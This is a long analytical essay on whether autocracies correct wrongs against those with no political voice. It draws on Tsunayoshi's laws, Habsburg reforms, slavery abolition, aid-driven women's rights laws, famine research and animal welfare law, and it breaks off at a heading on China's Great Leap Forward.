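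Tsunayoshi repeated his orders on children every few years, which suggests that people were ignoring them. Most regional lords made only token efforts to enforce the laws of compassion in their own domains. *Subsidies and Surveillance*, a chapter on infanticide in Japan, casts doubt on whether pregnancy registration ever reached even the villages the shogun governed directly. Abe, in *Aspects of the Era of Tsunayoshi Tokugawa from the Perspective of Bioethics*, mentions a samurai diarist who recorded more than 70 fishing trips during a ban on fishing for pleasure.

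Estimates of how many people suffered under the laws differ widely. Arai Hakuseki, who advised the next shogun, wrote of hundreds of thousands of victims. Bodart-Bailey takes this as a figure of speech, since the amnesties around the change of shogun pardoned 8,831 people for offences of every kind. Abe cites a count of 69 recorded punishments, including 13 executions, and adds that some records are unreliable.

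Even the lower figure includes serious wrongs. Tsunayoshi was sincerely concerned for animals and children, but he was not merciful towards people who disobeyed him. When a government veterinarian crucified a neighbour's dog for killing his duck, the court ordered him to kill himself. The laws on children could also be harsh on the poor. More than half of the 17 recorded punishments for abandoning children were given to women who had been paid to nurse the infants they abandoned.

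His successor, Ienobu, closed the dog pounds and repealed many of the laws in 1709. Tabi Samurai Japan's *The reign of Emperor Shotoku*, a page on a travel site, lists the ban on abandoning children as the only law he kept. Abe finds that the bans on abandoning cattle and horses also survived, along with the duty to care for the sick and for travellers who collapsed on the road.

The ban on abandoning children remained law but may have had little effect. Bodart-Bailey finds no further decree on abandoned children until 1734, and around 1720 the philosopher Ogyū Sorai complained about how many there were. The ban may even have done some harm. Abe describes a 1773 tract whose author urged parents to leave an unwanted child at a rich family's door rather than kill it, and takes this as a sign that some poor parents had turned from abandonment to infanticide.

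### Joseph II and Leopold of Tuscany

In eighteenth-century Europe a few monarchs used their nearly unchecked power to carry out reforms that Enlightenment writers had recommended. Historians call them enlightened absolutists. They included Joseph II, who ruled the Habsburg lands from 1780 to 1790, and his brother Leopold, Grand Duke of Tuscany.

In 1781 Joseph allowed peasants in Bohemia and neighbouring provinces to marry, learn a trade or leave the estate without their lord's permission, although they still owed the lord labour. He appealed to humanity and to the expected benefits for farming and industry. He also had a financial motive, because the state could tax peasants more if their lords took less from them. Revolt was a real possibility too. Bohemian peasants had risen in 1775, and Joseph extended personal freedom to Hungary in 1785, less than a year after a bloody rising in Transylvania.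 He may have sincerely believed in the reforms, but he is a poor example of a ruler who acted without pressure.

Joseph's most ambitious reform failed because it hurt the nobles. A law of 1789 would have replaced peasants' labour services with payments and let them keep about 70 per cent of what their land produced. Nobles resisted it, and Hungary came close to rebellion. In January 1790, a few weeks before his death, Joseph withdrew nearly all his Hungarian reforms, though he kept religious toleration and the peasants' personal freedom. His successor, Leopold, cancelled the law, and peasants continued to owe labour services until the revolutions of 1848.

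Leopold's abolition of the death penalty in Tuscany is a clearer case. He had already stopped executions when he issued a criminal code in 1786 that abolished torture and the death penalty. He drew on the philosopher Cesare Beccaria's argument that punishment deters crime better by being certain than by being cruel, and he stated that milder punishments had reduced crime in Tuscany. Condemned criminals are among the least powerful people in any country, and these had no movement behind them. The state gained some hard labour from convicts it would otherwise have hanged, but this benefit seems too small to explain the reform.

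Full abolition of the death penalty lasted less than four years. After riots in 1790, Leopold restored the penalty for people who led disturbances, and in 1795 his son Ferdinand III extended it to other crimes, including murder. A threat to public order thus helped undo a correction Leopold had made in calm times. This is consistent with the argument that rulers may treat people worse when threatened.

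### Slavery and foreign pressure

Foreigners can give a ruler reason to correct a wrong even when its victims cannot. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in November 1962, when Crown Prince Faisal included abolition in a ten-point reform programme. The slaves were few and scattered, and had little chance of rebelling. But the United States, the kingdom's main protector, had pressed for reform, and slavery embarrassed a monarchy that wanted American support. The government compensated owners for the slaves they freed.

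The Saudi monarchy was in danger when it abolished slavery. In September 1962 army officers had overthrown the ruler of neighbouring Yemen. Egypt, whose radio stations called for the end of the Arab monarchies, sent troops to support the officers. American support therefore mattered to the Saudis for security as well as prestige. Abolition shows that rulers may free people who pose no threat to them, but it does not refute the claim that autocracies correct only the errors that threaten their survival, because a foreign power can also threaten a regime's survival.

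Mauritania's military government abolished slavery by decree in 1981. It acted partly to improve the country's standing abroad, though descendants of slaves had also begun to organise and protest. The decree promised owners compensation and set no penalty for keeping a slave, so officials could tell foreigners that slavery was illegal without confronting the families who practised it.

Mauritania's parliament made slaveholding a crime only in 2007, under an elected president whom the army overthrew the next year, so that law does not count as a correction by an autocracy. In 2015 the government of Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had led the coup, raised the maximum prison sentence to 20 years and provided for special courts. Biram Dah Abeid, the country's best-known campaigner against slavery, was in prison at the time. A government concerned mainly with the victims would presumably have welcomed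 his help in finding them. Concern for foreign opinion, combined with fear of independent organisations at home, would explain both the law and his imprisonment.

### Women's rights and foreign donors

Statistical research on women's rights can show whether foreign pressure has a similar effect across many countries. Women are half the population and can state their interests, but in the most closed regimes they have no independent organisation to press them. Laos, a one-party state, passed a law in 2004 that guaranteed women equal pay and equal rights to marital property. The government recognised only its own women's organisation, which helped to draft the law.

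*Compliance or Camouflage?* (Donno, Fox and Kaasik, 2018) explains such laws by the way foreign donors judge governments. Since the 1990s, Western governments and international organisations have treated women's rights as part of democracy. A dictator who wants aid but cannot risk a fair election can improve women's position instead and claim progress towards democracy. Equal property rights give women more security without giving anyone a way to remove the ruler.

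Donno and colleagues tested this idea with records of new national laws in 89 countries from 1996 to 2015. For each country and year, they counted how many of 15 areas, such as domestic violence, property and employment, the new laws covered. If dictators were becoming more liberal in general, laws on women's rights should accompany freer elections. If they were using women's rights as a substitute for freer elections, the laws should follow foreign pressure while elections stayed the same.

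The results suggest that dictatorships pass laws on women's rights as a substitute for holding freer elections. Dictatorships that depended more on aid passed laws in more areas of women's rights but did not open up their elections. In democracies, dependence on aid went with somewhat freer elections and had no association with laws on women's rights. Legislation on women's rights increased fastest in dictatorships that held no multiparty elections, and by the mid-2000s these were passing as much of it each year as democracies and other dictatorships. The published version of the study, *International incentives for women's rights in dictatorships* (Donno, Fox and Kaasik, 2021), reports that dictatorships in the developing world have passed more laws on women's rights than democracies there.

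These are correlations, and donors may have influenced the laws in more than one way. When USAID, the American aid agency, assessed results, it counted the gender-related laws that a country drafted, proposed or adopted. Aid projects may therefore have helped write laws that rulers simply allowed through. The data also come mainly from the US State Department's human rights reports, so a country that attracted more American attention might appear to have passed more laws. Either explanation still gives foreigners an important part in the change.

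The strategy works only if donors reward it. *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies* (Bush, Donno and Zetterberg, 2024) tested whether they do in an experiment with 108 people who worked in development or democracy promotion. Participants saw pairs of imaginary autocracies with randomly varied features, and chose which was more democratic and which should receive a new aid programme worth $50 million a year. A law that made it easier for opposition parties to compete raised a country's chance of being chosen as the more democratic by 43 percentage points. A law giving women equal rights to property, inheritance and employment raised it by 23 points, and reserving 30 per cent of parliamentary seats for women raised it by 10.

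The law on economic rights also increased support for aid by nearly as much as the law on opposition parties did, while reserved seats made almost no difference. Only 12 per cent of the people invited took part, and just over half the participants were Swedish. But the researchers repeated the experiment with American citizens and again found that economic rights for women improved a country's reputation and its chance of aid. The experiment shows that a dictator could expect a reward, but not that any particular dictator acted to get it.

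Autocrats also have domestic reasons to expand women's rights. Democracy Paradox's *How Autocrats Instrumentalize Women’s Rights* (2023) explains that reforms can win women's support, draw the women's movement into the regime and take supporters away from conservative opponents. Bush and colleagues cite Aili Mari Tripp's finding that governments in north-west Africa used women's rights, including changes to family law, against religious opposition movements. They also cite work by Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg on Tanzania, where the ruling party's women's wing selected loyal candidates for the seats reserved for women. The rulers in both places benefited at home, whether or not they feared a revolt by women.

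*Appointment of Women to Authoritarian Cabinets in Africa* reports no evidence that autocrats appoint more women as ministers when they become more repressive and need to repair their reputations. One might expect them to do so if every concession to women were meant to impress foreigners. Some autocrats who hold elections do, however, seem to use such appointments to signal their commitment to democracy and equality.

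A new law may not improve anyone's life. Donno and colleagues measured legislation but not enforcement, partly because rulers control legislation directly. Human Rights Watch's *As Women's Rights Are Dismantled, So Is Democracy* (2026) reports that authoritarian regimes still restrict the rights of women and girls more severely than democracies that respect rights. A ruler who wants a better reputation may do best by passing a law that officials ignore, as long as foreigners don't check whether it is enforced.

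### Survival threats and other costs

If the claim is only about survival, it cannot explain all of these corrections. Leopold was not facing a revolt when he abolished the death penalty, and Tsunayoshi had nothing to fear from prisoners or infants. A dictator who passes an equal-pay law to get aid may want the money without needing it to stay in power. Losing aid could endanger the regime in some very poor countries, but probably not in all the countries that Donno and colleagues studied.

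Most cases fit the wider version of the claim, that any loss to the rulers can prompt a correction. Aid is a particularly good test of that version because researchers can measure a country's dependence on it before the government passes a law. Reputation is harder to measure, but the experiment by Bush and colleagues shows that it can affect decisions about money.

Tsunayoshi's laws on infants are the hardest to fit into the wider version of the claim. Abandoned infants did him no obvious harm, and his orders gave officials extra work that they resented. His mother may have pressed him to act, but he did not depend on her to stay in office. A defender could reply that the shogunate wanted more taxpayers, or that every decree the lords had to obey increased his authority. Both are possible, but without evidence that Tsunayoshi thought this way, conviction is the simpler explanation.

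A defender could also argue that Tsunayoshi corrected very little, given how many parents went on abandoning children. That objection is fair if a correction means ending the harm. It is weaker if the question is whether an autocrat will ever use his power for beings who can give him nothing in return, because Tsunayoshi did so, though with limited success.

### Protections without defenders

A protection that rests on one ruler's conviction is in danger when he dies, because the people who paid for it usually remain. When Tsunayoshi died in 1709, the lords and townspeople who had financed his dog pounds were still there, and Ienobu closed the pounds. Tsunayoshi had also nearly ended the shogun's sport of hunting with hawks. This spared the dogs that were fed to the hawks and helped farmers, whom the authorities had forbidden to drive wild birds off their crops. The eighth shogun, Yoshimune,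 revived the sport after a break of some 35 years, although a scholar in his own government complained of the hardship it caused.

The protections that survived Tsunayoshi cost less than the dog pounds and were more useful to officials. A rule against abandoning sick horses kept carcasses off the roads, and care for travellers made the roads safer. This fits the view that rulers keep a protection when it costs them little or benefits them. But the ban on abandoning children also survived, and infants had no more political influence than dogs. A protection may therefore last even if none of its beneficiaries defend it, as long as other people come to regard it as normal or make it part of their work.

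Something like this may have happened in the domain of Kaga, whose government copied the registration of pregnancies in the mid-1690s. *Subsidies and Surveillance* reports that Kaga seems to have continued its policies against child abandonment for generations, though the surviving records are limited. When the shogunate asked all domains to forward a ban on infanticide in 1767, Kaga's officials replied that newborns there were already safe. They may have exaggerated, but nearly 60 years after Tsunayoshi's death they had evidently come to treat the safety of newborns as part of good government.

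Reforms for people who can speak may also give those people the means to defend the reforms. Once Habsburg peasants could leave an estate, a lord who tried to bind them again would have had to catch them and bring them back. Their personal freedom outlived Joseph, whereas his law of 1789 ended before they had benefited from it for long. In Mauritania, former slaves and their descendants could campaign for criminal penalties after the decree of 1981, though they risked prison. Women who own property have more to live on if they oppose a later government that tries to take their rights away.

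Foreign pressure can preserve a protection after the ruler who granted it is gone, but only while foreigners still care. The United States closed USAID in 2025, and other donors may also lose interest in women's rights or decide that an autocrat's military help matters more. Human Rights Watch describes a new generation of authoritarian governments that openly treat gender and sexuality as enemies. Where women have organised, such a government must overcome their resistance to repeal their rights. Animals cannot organise, so any law that protects them, including modern animal law in democracies, depends on people willing to defend it.

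## Whether democracies do better by those who cannot speak

Animals cannot vote in a democracy, just as they could not under the shogun Tsunayoshi. A party that spent taxpayers' money on hens or on people not yet born could lose to one that spent it on voters. If elected governments also correct only the errors that cost them support, the claim may be true of autocracies but would not distinguish them from democracies.

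Most rich countries are democracies, and rich countries can more easily afford clinics and spacious barns, so a fair comparison has to account for wealth. It should also separate the effects of elections from those of the freedoms that usually accompany them. Someone free to publish photographs of a slaughterhouse can help animals even in a country where few people vote.

### Famine and the free press

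The best-known evidence in favour of democracy concerns people who can speak but have little power. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famine victims usually starve because they cannot afford food, so even a poor country's government can save them by hiring them for public works. Sen's examples are India in 1973 and Zimbabwe and Botswana in the early 1980s, all of which fed their people through natural disasters. A government will make the effort if it faces elections, opposition parties and critical newspapers, but may not if it faces none of these.

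India's history shows that knowing how to prevent a famine is not enough. In the 1880s British officials began to draw up Famine Codes, which set out how to provide public works for people who could work and direct relief for those who could not. In 1943 about 3 million people died in a famine in Bengal. The governor told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because the codes would then have obliged him to provide relief. Independent India kept much the same procedures, but now had opposition politicians and journalists who could force officials to use them.

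Democratic governments act against famine because newspapers and protesters turn the wider public against them. The victims' own votes are too few to explain it. In a 2008 lecture to the Indian parliament, Sen pointed out that a famine typically threatens less than 10 per cent of the population, and often far less. A government could lose all of those votes and still win the next election. Famine victims in a democracy thus depend on other people's outrage, much as animals do, although the victims can also describe what is happening to them.

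Sen's claim is limited to independent countries, and he counts the Bengal famine of 1943 and the Irish famine of the 1840s as famines under alien rule. That is reasonable if the question is whether self-government protects people. But in both cases a parliamentary government with a fairly free press failed people who had little or no power to remove it. Bengalis could not vote in British elections. Ireland elected members of the British Parliament in the 1840s, when about a million people died in the famine, but few Irishmen could vote and most members represented other parts of the United Kingdom.

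### Famines that elected governments failed to prevent

Critics of Sen often cite Bihar, a state in northern India with about 50 million people, where the harvest failed in 1966 and 1967. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen 2003) uses Bihar as a counterexample and argues that Sen relies partly on untested assumptions about human motives. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer 2007) calculates from official death records that 50,000 to 175,000 more people died than usual. Demographers consider these records too poor to confirm or rule out a famine on that scale.

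An approaching election seems to have delayed relief in Bihar. The state government refused to declare a famine before the vote, which it lost, and its successor made the declaration. The central government at first denied that the crisis was severe. Bihar eventually received about half the grain it had asked for, mostly from the United States rather than from other Indian states.

Plümper and Neumayer attribute such failures to the cost of relief to people who are not hungry, who may have to pay higher taxes or food prices. Any government, elected or not, will compare the support it would lose by acting with the support it would lose by doing nothing. If the hungry are few and the rest of the public doesn't care about them, doing nothing may be the safer choice. As selectorate theory predicts, regimes differ in the kind of relief they give. An autocrat can limit relief to the members of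 the elite who need it, while an elected government has to feed everyone in the area.

They tested this theory on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. Nine of the 35 famines with recorded deaths in their data, roughly a quarter, occurred in democracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, so democracies had almost their proportional share of famines. But their famines killed 43,000 people on average, compared with 82,000 in autocracies. Each average depends heavily on one disaster. The average for democracies falls to about 17,000 without Sudan in 1988, and the average for autocracies falls to about 25,000 without Bangladesh in 1974.

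After also controlling for income per person, population, population density and civil war, Plümper and Neumayer found that each step up a seven-point scale of political rights went with about 54 per cent fewer expected deaths. A second measure of democracy gave a weaker result, which fell just short of statistical significance in a simpler version of the model. Democracies and autocracies both made better use of food aid when famine affected a larger share of the population, but democracies were much more responsive. An autocracy reduced deaths as much as a democracy only when famine affected about four times as large a share of its people.

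The model predicts many deaths in democracies too if they receive no food aid. More recent evidence on ordinary hunger is more favorable to democracies. Food Manufacturing's *Hunger Rises as Food Aid Falls* reports that sharp cuts in food aid led to greater food insecurity in autocracies, such as Eswatini after 2010, while democracies kept their people fed. Elected governments may be able to replace lost aid in a normal year but not during a famine.

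The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), by Alex de Waal, compares famines with scores for freedom of expression. The largest famines occurred where people had little freedom to report them. In some of the exceptions, the government was too weak to act. Malawi had a free press and competing parties when famine struck in 2002. Rubin's *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (2008) blames the government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

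In most of the other exceptions, the victims belonged to a minority that the government was fighting or could safely ignore. The 1988 famine in southern Sudan, which killed about 250,000 people, took place under an elected parliamentary government at war with southern rebels. De Waal's list also includes Gaza, whose residents cannot vote in Israeli elections. A free press can report that a minority is starving, but the reports may not move a majority that regards the minority as an enemy.

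Elections and freedom of expression usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which prevents famine. Statistical work that separates civil liberties from voting and party competition links fewer famines mainly to civil liberties. But the measure of civil liberties is too broad to show whether the press, the right to protest or something else matters most.

### India's ordinary deaths and China's famine

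Long-term hunger kills people a few at a time and rarely makes the news, so the pressure that prevents famines works less well against it. India and China were about equally poor in the late 1940s, and life expectancy in both was close to 40 years. By the mid-1980s it had reached the upper 60s in China but only the middle to upper 50s in India, and Indian children were more than three times as likely as Chinese children to die before age five.

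Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated how many extra deaths this gap meant for India. In 1986 India's death rate was 12 per thousand people and China's was 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference amounted to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India lost more people to its higher ordinary mortality every eight years than China lost in the famine of 1958 to 1961, even on an estimate of 29.5 million famine deaths.

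Differences in wealth do not explain the gap. Income per person was similar in the two countries in 1986, and China had made most of its progress while it was still very poor. It produced about 305 kilograms of grain per person a year in the mid-1970s, almost the same as in the mid-1950s. But it had built clinics and trained basic health workers across the countryside. It had more than twice as many doctors per person as India and nearly three times as many nurses. Its public food distribution also reached rural areas, while India's was largely confined to towns and cities.

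The estimate relies on crude death rates, which depend partly on how many old people and infants a country has, and on Chinese statistics, which were unreliable. China also did unusually well for an autocracy, so the comparison shows what an autocracy can achieve, not what is typical. The Indian state of Kerala, which had competitive elections under the same national constitution as the rest of India, achieved results comparable to China's through public health care and schooling, so democracy was not the obstacle in India.

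In The New York Review of Books in 2011, Sen attributed the difference to which problems become political issues. Indian parties could win elections without promising to end undernourishment, because much of the press and the middle class paid little attention to it. China's leaders were strongly committed to reducing poverty, illiteracy and disease, although no voter could hold them to it. This supports the view that some autocrats act on conviction, though healthy and literate workers were also useful to China's leaders.

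China's progress depended on its leaders' continued commitment. The reforms of 1979 ended the general entitlement to medical care, and most people had to buy their own insurance. Over the next two decades, China's lead over India in life expectancy shrank from 14 years to 7. Sen argues that a functioning democracy could not have abolished an established right so easily. The government began to restore the entitlement in 2004, and by 2011 the lead had grown to about nine years. The government corrected its error without an election, but only after a quarter of a century.

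Poor Indians could vote throughout this period, yet many went hungry for decades under governments they helped to elect. Beings that cannot vote can therefore hardly rely on elections to protect them.

### Infant mortality

Infants cannot vote, but their parents can, and parents usually care a great deal about whether their children survive. If elections help the voiceless through the votes of people who love them, democracies should have lower infant mortality than autocracies of similar wealth.

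Several early cross-national studies found that democracies do better by those who cannot speak. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Ross argued that this result was partly due to missing data. Autocracies that had performed well often did not report the figures researchers needed, so studies left them out and made autocracies look worse than they were. Ross filled in missing values for 168 countries between 1970 and 2000, allowed for lasting differences between countries, and found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Democracies did spend more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go mainly to people with middle and high incomes.

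South Korea shows how well an autocracy can do. Its infant mortality fell from 85 per thousand births in 1960 to 27 in 1985, mostly under authoritarian governments. But even these governments faced student protests and vocal dissent, which may have encouraged them to raise living standards.

Kudamatsu used surveys of mothers in 28 African countries to compare children born to the same mother before and after her country became democratic. This removes the influence of anything about the mother that stays the same, such as her childhood or ethnic group. Infant mortality was 1.2 percentage points lower after democratisation, a fall of about 12 per cent from the average.

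John Gerring and colleagues offer a possible reason why the results differ. They found that infant mortality depends less on whether a country is democratic in a given year than on how much experience of democracy it has accumulated over the past century. Parties may need decades to build clinics and to learn that voters reward them for it. A study of changes over only 30 years could miss much of this effect. Accumulated experience would not explain the rapid improvement in Kudamatsu's African sample, where democracy was new. But many of those countries started with very high mortality, and cheap measures can save many lives where mortality is high.

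How researchers control for wealth can also affect the answer. If democracy makes a country richer and the extra money pays for vaccines, then comparing only countries with equal incomes leaves out part of democracy's effect. If researchers don't control for income at all, they credit democracy with the effects of wealth that has other causes. Overall, the evidence suggests that democracy helps infants somewhat, but not in every country and not by enough to make up for an uninterested government.

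### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how far a country will sometimes go for people who have no vote in it. In the years before 1807, British ships carried about half of all slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years Britain used its navy, treaties and bribes to make other countries give it up.

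Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 per cent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in it, mainly from disease. Britain spent only 0.05 per cent of national income on the navy, diplomacy and the courts, and another 0.09 per cent on compensation to slave owners. Most of the rest was lost trade. To calculate that loss, Kaufmann and Pape had to estimate how British trade would have developed if the country had kept its slaves, so the total is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. Even a quarter of it would exceed the 0.23 per cent of national income that rich countries gave on average as aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

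Britain's campaign against the slave trade brought it almost no economic or military benefit. Parliament debated and voted on whether to withdraw the expensive naval patrols off West Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the researchers Gwee and Tan analyzed these votes and found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the most important reason for supporting the patrols.

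Britain was not a democracy by modern standards when the abolition campaign began. Even after the electoral reform of 1832, only one adult man in seven could vote. But people without votes could sign petitions. In 1791 and 1792 abolitionists presented Parliament with 519 petitions carrying about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of all adult men. People at the time noted that more people had signed the petitions than had elected the House of Commons.

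Only about 30 members of the Commons were firmly committed to abolition, and the slave owners and traders had roughly as many reliable supporters. Political convenience could sway the rest. Kaufmann and Pape explain that conservatives needed to show that an unrepresentative Parliament could listen to the public, and giving way on the slave trade threatened their power less than giving more people the vote. The opposition Whigs supported abolition because it was the most popular reform they had a chance of passing.

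Repression in the 1790s shows how much the abolitionist campaign depended on freedom of association. The government, frightened by the French Revolution, arrested reformers, opened letters and banned meetings of more than 50 people. But it left religious organisations alone. Because the abolitionists relied on these, their movement survived when most other reform groups did not, and it was ready when the political mood changed.

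The rulers who conceded abolition were partly protecting themselves, as selectorate theory would predict. Slaves on the other side of the ocean could not have threatened Parliament politically, but British campaigners, most of them Protestants outside the Church of England, did so by taking up their cause. The campaigners were not entirely selfless, since they associated slavery with the corrupt establishment that denied them equal rights, and many feared that God would punish the whole country for tolerating it. But they had to pay more for sugar, and many lost business, so material interests cannot explain what they did.

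The slaves could speak for themselves but had no power. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom, published a widely read autobiography in 1789. Slaves in the French colony that became Haiti rebelled in 1791, and an uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 made emancipation more urgent. In 1833 Parliament, like the Russian tsar, compensated the people who had done the wrong, voting to pay slave owners £20 million. The freed people received nothing, and most had to work for their former owners without pay for several more years.

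Denmark, an absolute monarchy, had acted earlier, but at little cost. In 1792 it announced that it would end its slave trade from 1803. The trade mattered little to the Danish economy, the forts in Africa were expensive, and ministers expected Britain and France to abolish their own trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. According to the claim about costs, an autocracy can make this kind of correction, but not one like Britain's sixty-year campaign.

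The United States had much wider suffrage than Britain. By the 1830s nearly all white men could vote, yet slavery survived until the Civil War, three decades after Britain voted to end it in its colonies. Southern states suppressed antislavery writings, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider antislavery petitions. Censorship was only part of the reason slavery lasted longer in the United States, because slavery was far more central to the American economy and many slave owners were voters. But the comparison suggests that a broad electorate cannot replace the freedom to speak for people outside it.

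### Cages and the ballot

Animals cannot rebel or write about their own lives. In 1822, when few people in Britain could vote, Parliament passed one of the first national laws against cruelty to farm animals. Two years later, campaigners founded what is now the RSPCA to enforce it. They included William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the parliamentary fight against slavery. The freedom to form associations therefore helped both slaves and cattle before Britain was a democracy.

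Later democratic governments allowed factory farming. Forethought notes that it did not exist in 1900 and that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. Much of the industry grew up in rich democracies, whose voters wanted cheap meat and eggs. If mistreatment on this scale is a moral error, democracies have been slow to correct it despite having full information and plenty of money.

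The European Union has some of the world's strictest rules for farm animals. It banned narrow crates for older calves from 2007, the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, and individual stalls for sows during most of pregnancy from 2013. It still allows larger "enriched" cages for hens, and crates that stop a sow from turning round while she gives birth and nurses her piglets.

Campaigners then used a procedure that lets citizens petition the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and collected about 1.4 million valid signatures for an end to caged farming. In June 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but that year it made proposals only on the transport of animals and on the breeding and sale of cats and dogs. Food prices had risen sharply, and farm organisations warned of higher costs. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public again and planned a proposal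 for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a law, and would probably give farmers years to adapt.

Organised citizens obtained a promise, but the Commission could break it with little political damage. Hens could not protest at the delay, and few voters choose a party for its position on cages. Farmers, by contrast, could protest, and did so with tractors in Brussels in early 2024.

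When voters decide directly, the cost to each of them seems to matter. In September 2022 nearly 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming within 25 years, and only one canton, the city of Basel, supported it. The proposal would have required all farm animals to be kept to at least the 2018 standards of the country's leading organic label, and would have applied the same requirement to imported food. The government had warned of higher prices and of conflict with trade agreements.

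Swiss voters had shown some concern for animals before 2022. In 1978 more than 80 per cent of them approved a law that led to the end of battery cages for hens by 1992, twenty years before the EU's ban. In Massachusetts in 2016, almost 78 per cent of voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. Each shopper stood to pay a little more for a few products under those measures, whereas the Swiss proposal of 2022 would have affected nearly all meat, milk and eggs. As with the illustrative coalition whose members each pay more for food, adding voters does not reduce what each of them pays for such a reform.

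These votes are evidence against the strictest version of the view that elections reward only attention to voters. Massachusetts voters used an election to help animals that could do nothing for them, at some expense to themselves. But they could do so only because campaigners had put the question on the ballot and persuaded them that it mattered.

### Animal protection under autocrats

Ashoka and Tsunayoshi protected animals by command, and some modern autocracies have done the same. Nazi Germany passed the most detailed early example in November 1933. Germany's criminal code had previously punished cruelty to animals only when it was public or caused offence. The new law made it a crime to torment or roughly mistreat any animal without need, punishable by up to two years in prison. It also banned the force-feeding of poultry and restricted experiments on living animals, though scientists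 could get permits and continued to perform many of them.

The law is evidence that a dictatorship can legislate for animals when no revolt or foreign pressure requires it. It is weaker evidence that the regime was prepared to pay for their welfare, because Germany had a large animal protection movement whose members it could please at little expense. The regime also used concern for animals against Jews. A separate law of April 1933 required butchers to stun animals before slaughter, which in effect banned kosher slaughter, and in 1942 the government forbade Jews to keep pets. Some Nazi leaders may well have cared about animals even while they were organising the murder of millions of people.

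The German law outlasted the regime and remained the basis of West German animal protection until a new law replaced it in 1972. By then people were free to campaign for stricter rules, and courts and journalists could look into violations. An autocrat may therefore introduce a protection that gains its defenders later.

China's ban on eating wild animals is a better test of the claim about costs, because its exceptions indicate what the government wanted. In February 2020, as Covid-19 spread, China's national legislature banned eating nearly all wild land animals and trading them for food. The ban put many breeders out of business, and local governments compensated some of them. But farmers could still raise foxes, mink and raccoon dogs for fur, and licensed businesses could still use some wild animals in traditional medicine. Animals suffer no less on fur farms than in food markets, but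 the exceptions make sense if the government mainly wanted to prevent disease while protecting valuable industries.

The timing supports the same conclusion. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, which scientists also traced to wild animals in food markets, the Chinese government restricted the trade. It allowed businesses to breed and sell 54 species again that August, shortly after the epidemic ended. The restriction of 2020 has lasted longer, and the revised wildlife law that took effect in 2023 kept much of it. The pandemic had damaged the economy and the country's reputation, which gave the rulers a far stronger reason to keep the restriction.

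Cruelty that endangers only animals has not led to the same result. Chinese legal scholars published a draft animal protection law in 2009 and soon narrowed it to a ban on cruelty, but the government did not adopt it. In 2025 China still had no national law against cruelty to animals in general, though it had rules for wildlife and laboratory animals. This fits the claim that autocracies correct only the errors that threaten the regime. However, many poorer democracies also have weak or rarely enforced cruelty laws, and the United States leaves the treatment of farm animals largely to the states, many of which exempt common farming practices.

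A cross-national index would be the natural way to see whether regime type matters. In 2020 the charity World Animal Protection graded the animal welfare laws and policies of 50 countries from A to G. No country received an A, and the six that received a B were all rich European democracies, including Switzerland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The United States received a D, and Japan received an E, the same grade as China.

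The index supports only a rough conclusion. It measures what governments have written into law and policy, not how many animals live in cages or how often inspectors visit, so a country with a strong law and huge factory farms can score better than one where most chickens still live in a yard. The 50 countries also include too few rich autocracies to separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth. Japan and the United States show that a rich democracy can still give animals weak legal protection. Perhaps northern Europe's long history of animal protection societies explains its high grades better than its elections do.

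### Elections and the freedom to speak for others

Elections seem to help the voiceless most when other people have already made their treatment a public issue. Slaves could not vote for British politicians around 1800, and pigs cannot vote in Massachusetts, but in both places organised campaigners gave people who could influence the government a reason to care. Where nobody had done this, as with chronic hunger in much of India, even the victims' own votes achieved little for decades.

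Elections may still matter, because a petition is more persuasive when a politician can lose office for ignoring it. They also make it harder for a government to suppress its critics permanently. Few autocracies have allowed full freedom to publish and organise for long, so historians have hardly any modern cases of those freedoms without competitive elections. Britain before 1832 is a useful exception, but its parliament had real power and politicians competed to control it.

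People in China campaign for animals, sometimes successfully. In 2011 about 200 volunteers stopped a lorry carrying some 500 dogs to slaughter near Beijing, and eventually bought the animals. In 2020 the city of Shenzhen banned the eating of dogs and cats. Campaigners can succeed when officials sympathise or when the government has little to lose from a change. But campaigners cannot form an opposition party or count on the right to publish an investigation that embarrasses a state-owned farm. Since 2017 foreign charities have also had to register with the police and find an official sponsor.

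Democratic governments sometimes try to restrict the same kind of information. Several American states have passed what critics call "ag-gag" laws, which ban entering farms under false pretences or filming there in secret. Idaho did so in 2014 after an animal rights group released a video of workers beating dairy cows. Campaigners and journalists sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the ban on filming as a violation of free speech, although it upheld other parts of the law. Elected legislators had passed the ban, and the court overturned it to protect the constitutional rights of people, rather than any right of the cows.

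## China's retreats from collective farming after the famine

China's Communist government pushed farmers into ever larger collectives during the 1950s, then retreated from collective farming twice. Between 1960 and 1962 it ended a famine but kept the collectives. Between 1978 and 1984 it let families farm for themselves again. Both changes helped hundreds of millions of villagers who had almost no say in government. If the leaders acted because villagers were dying, the case weakens the claim that autocracies correct only errors that hurt their rulers, but it supports the claim if they acted because of shortages in the cities, lost revenue or conflict within the party.

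### The Great Leap Forward

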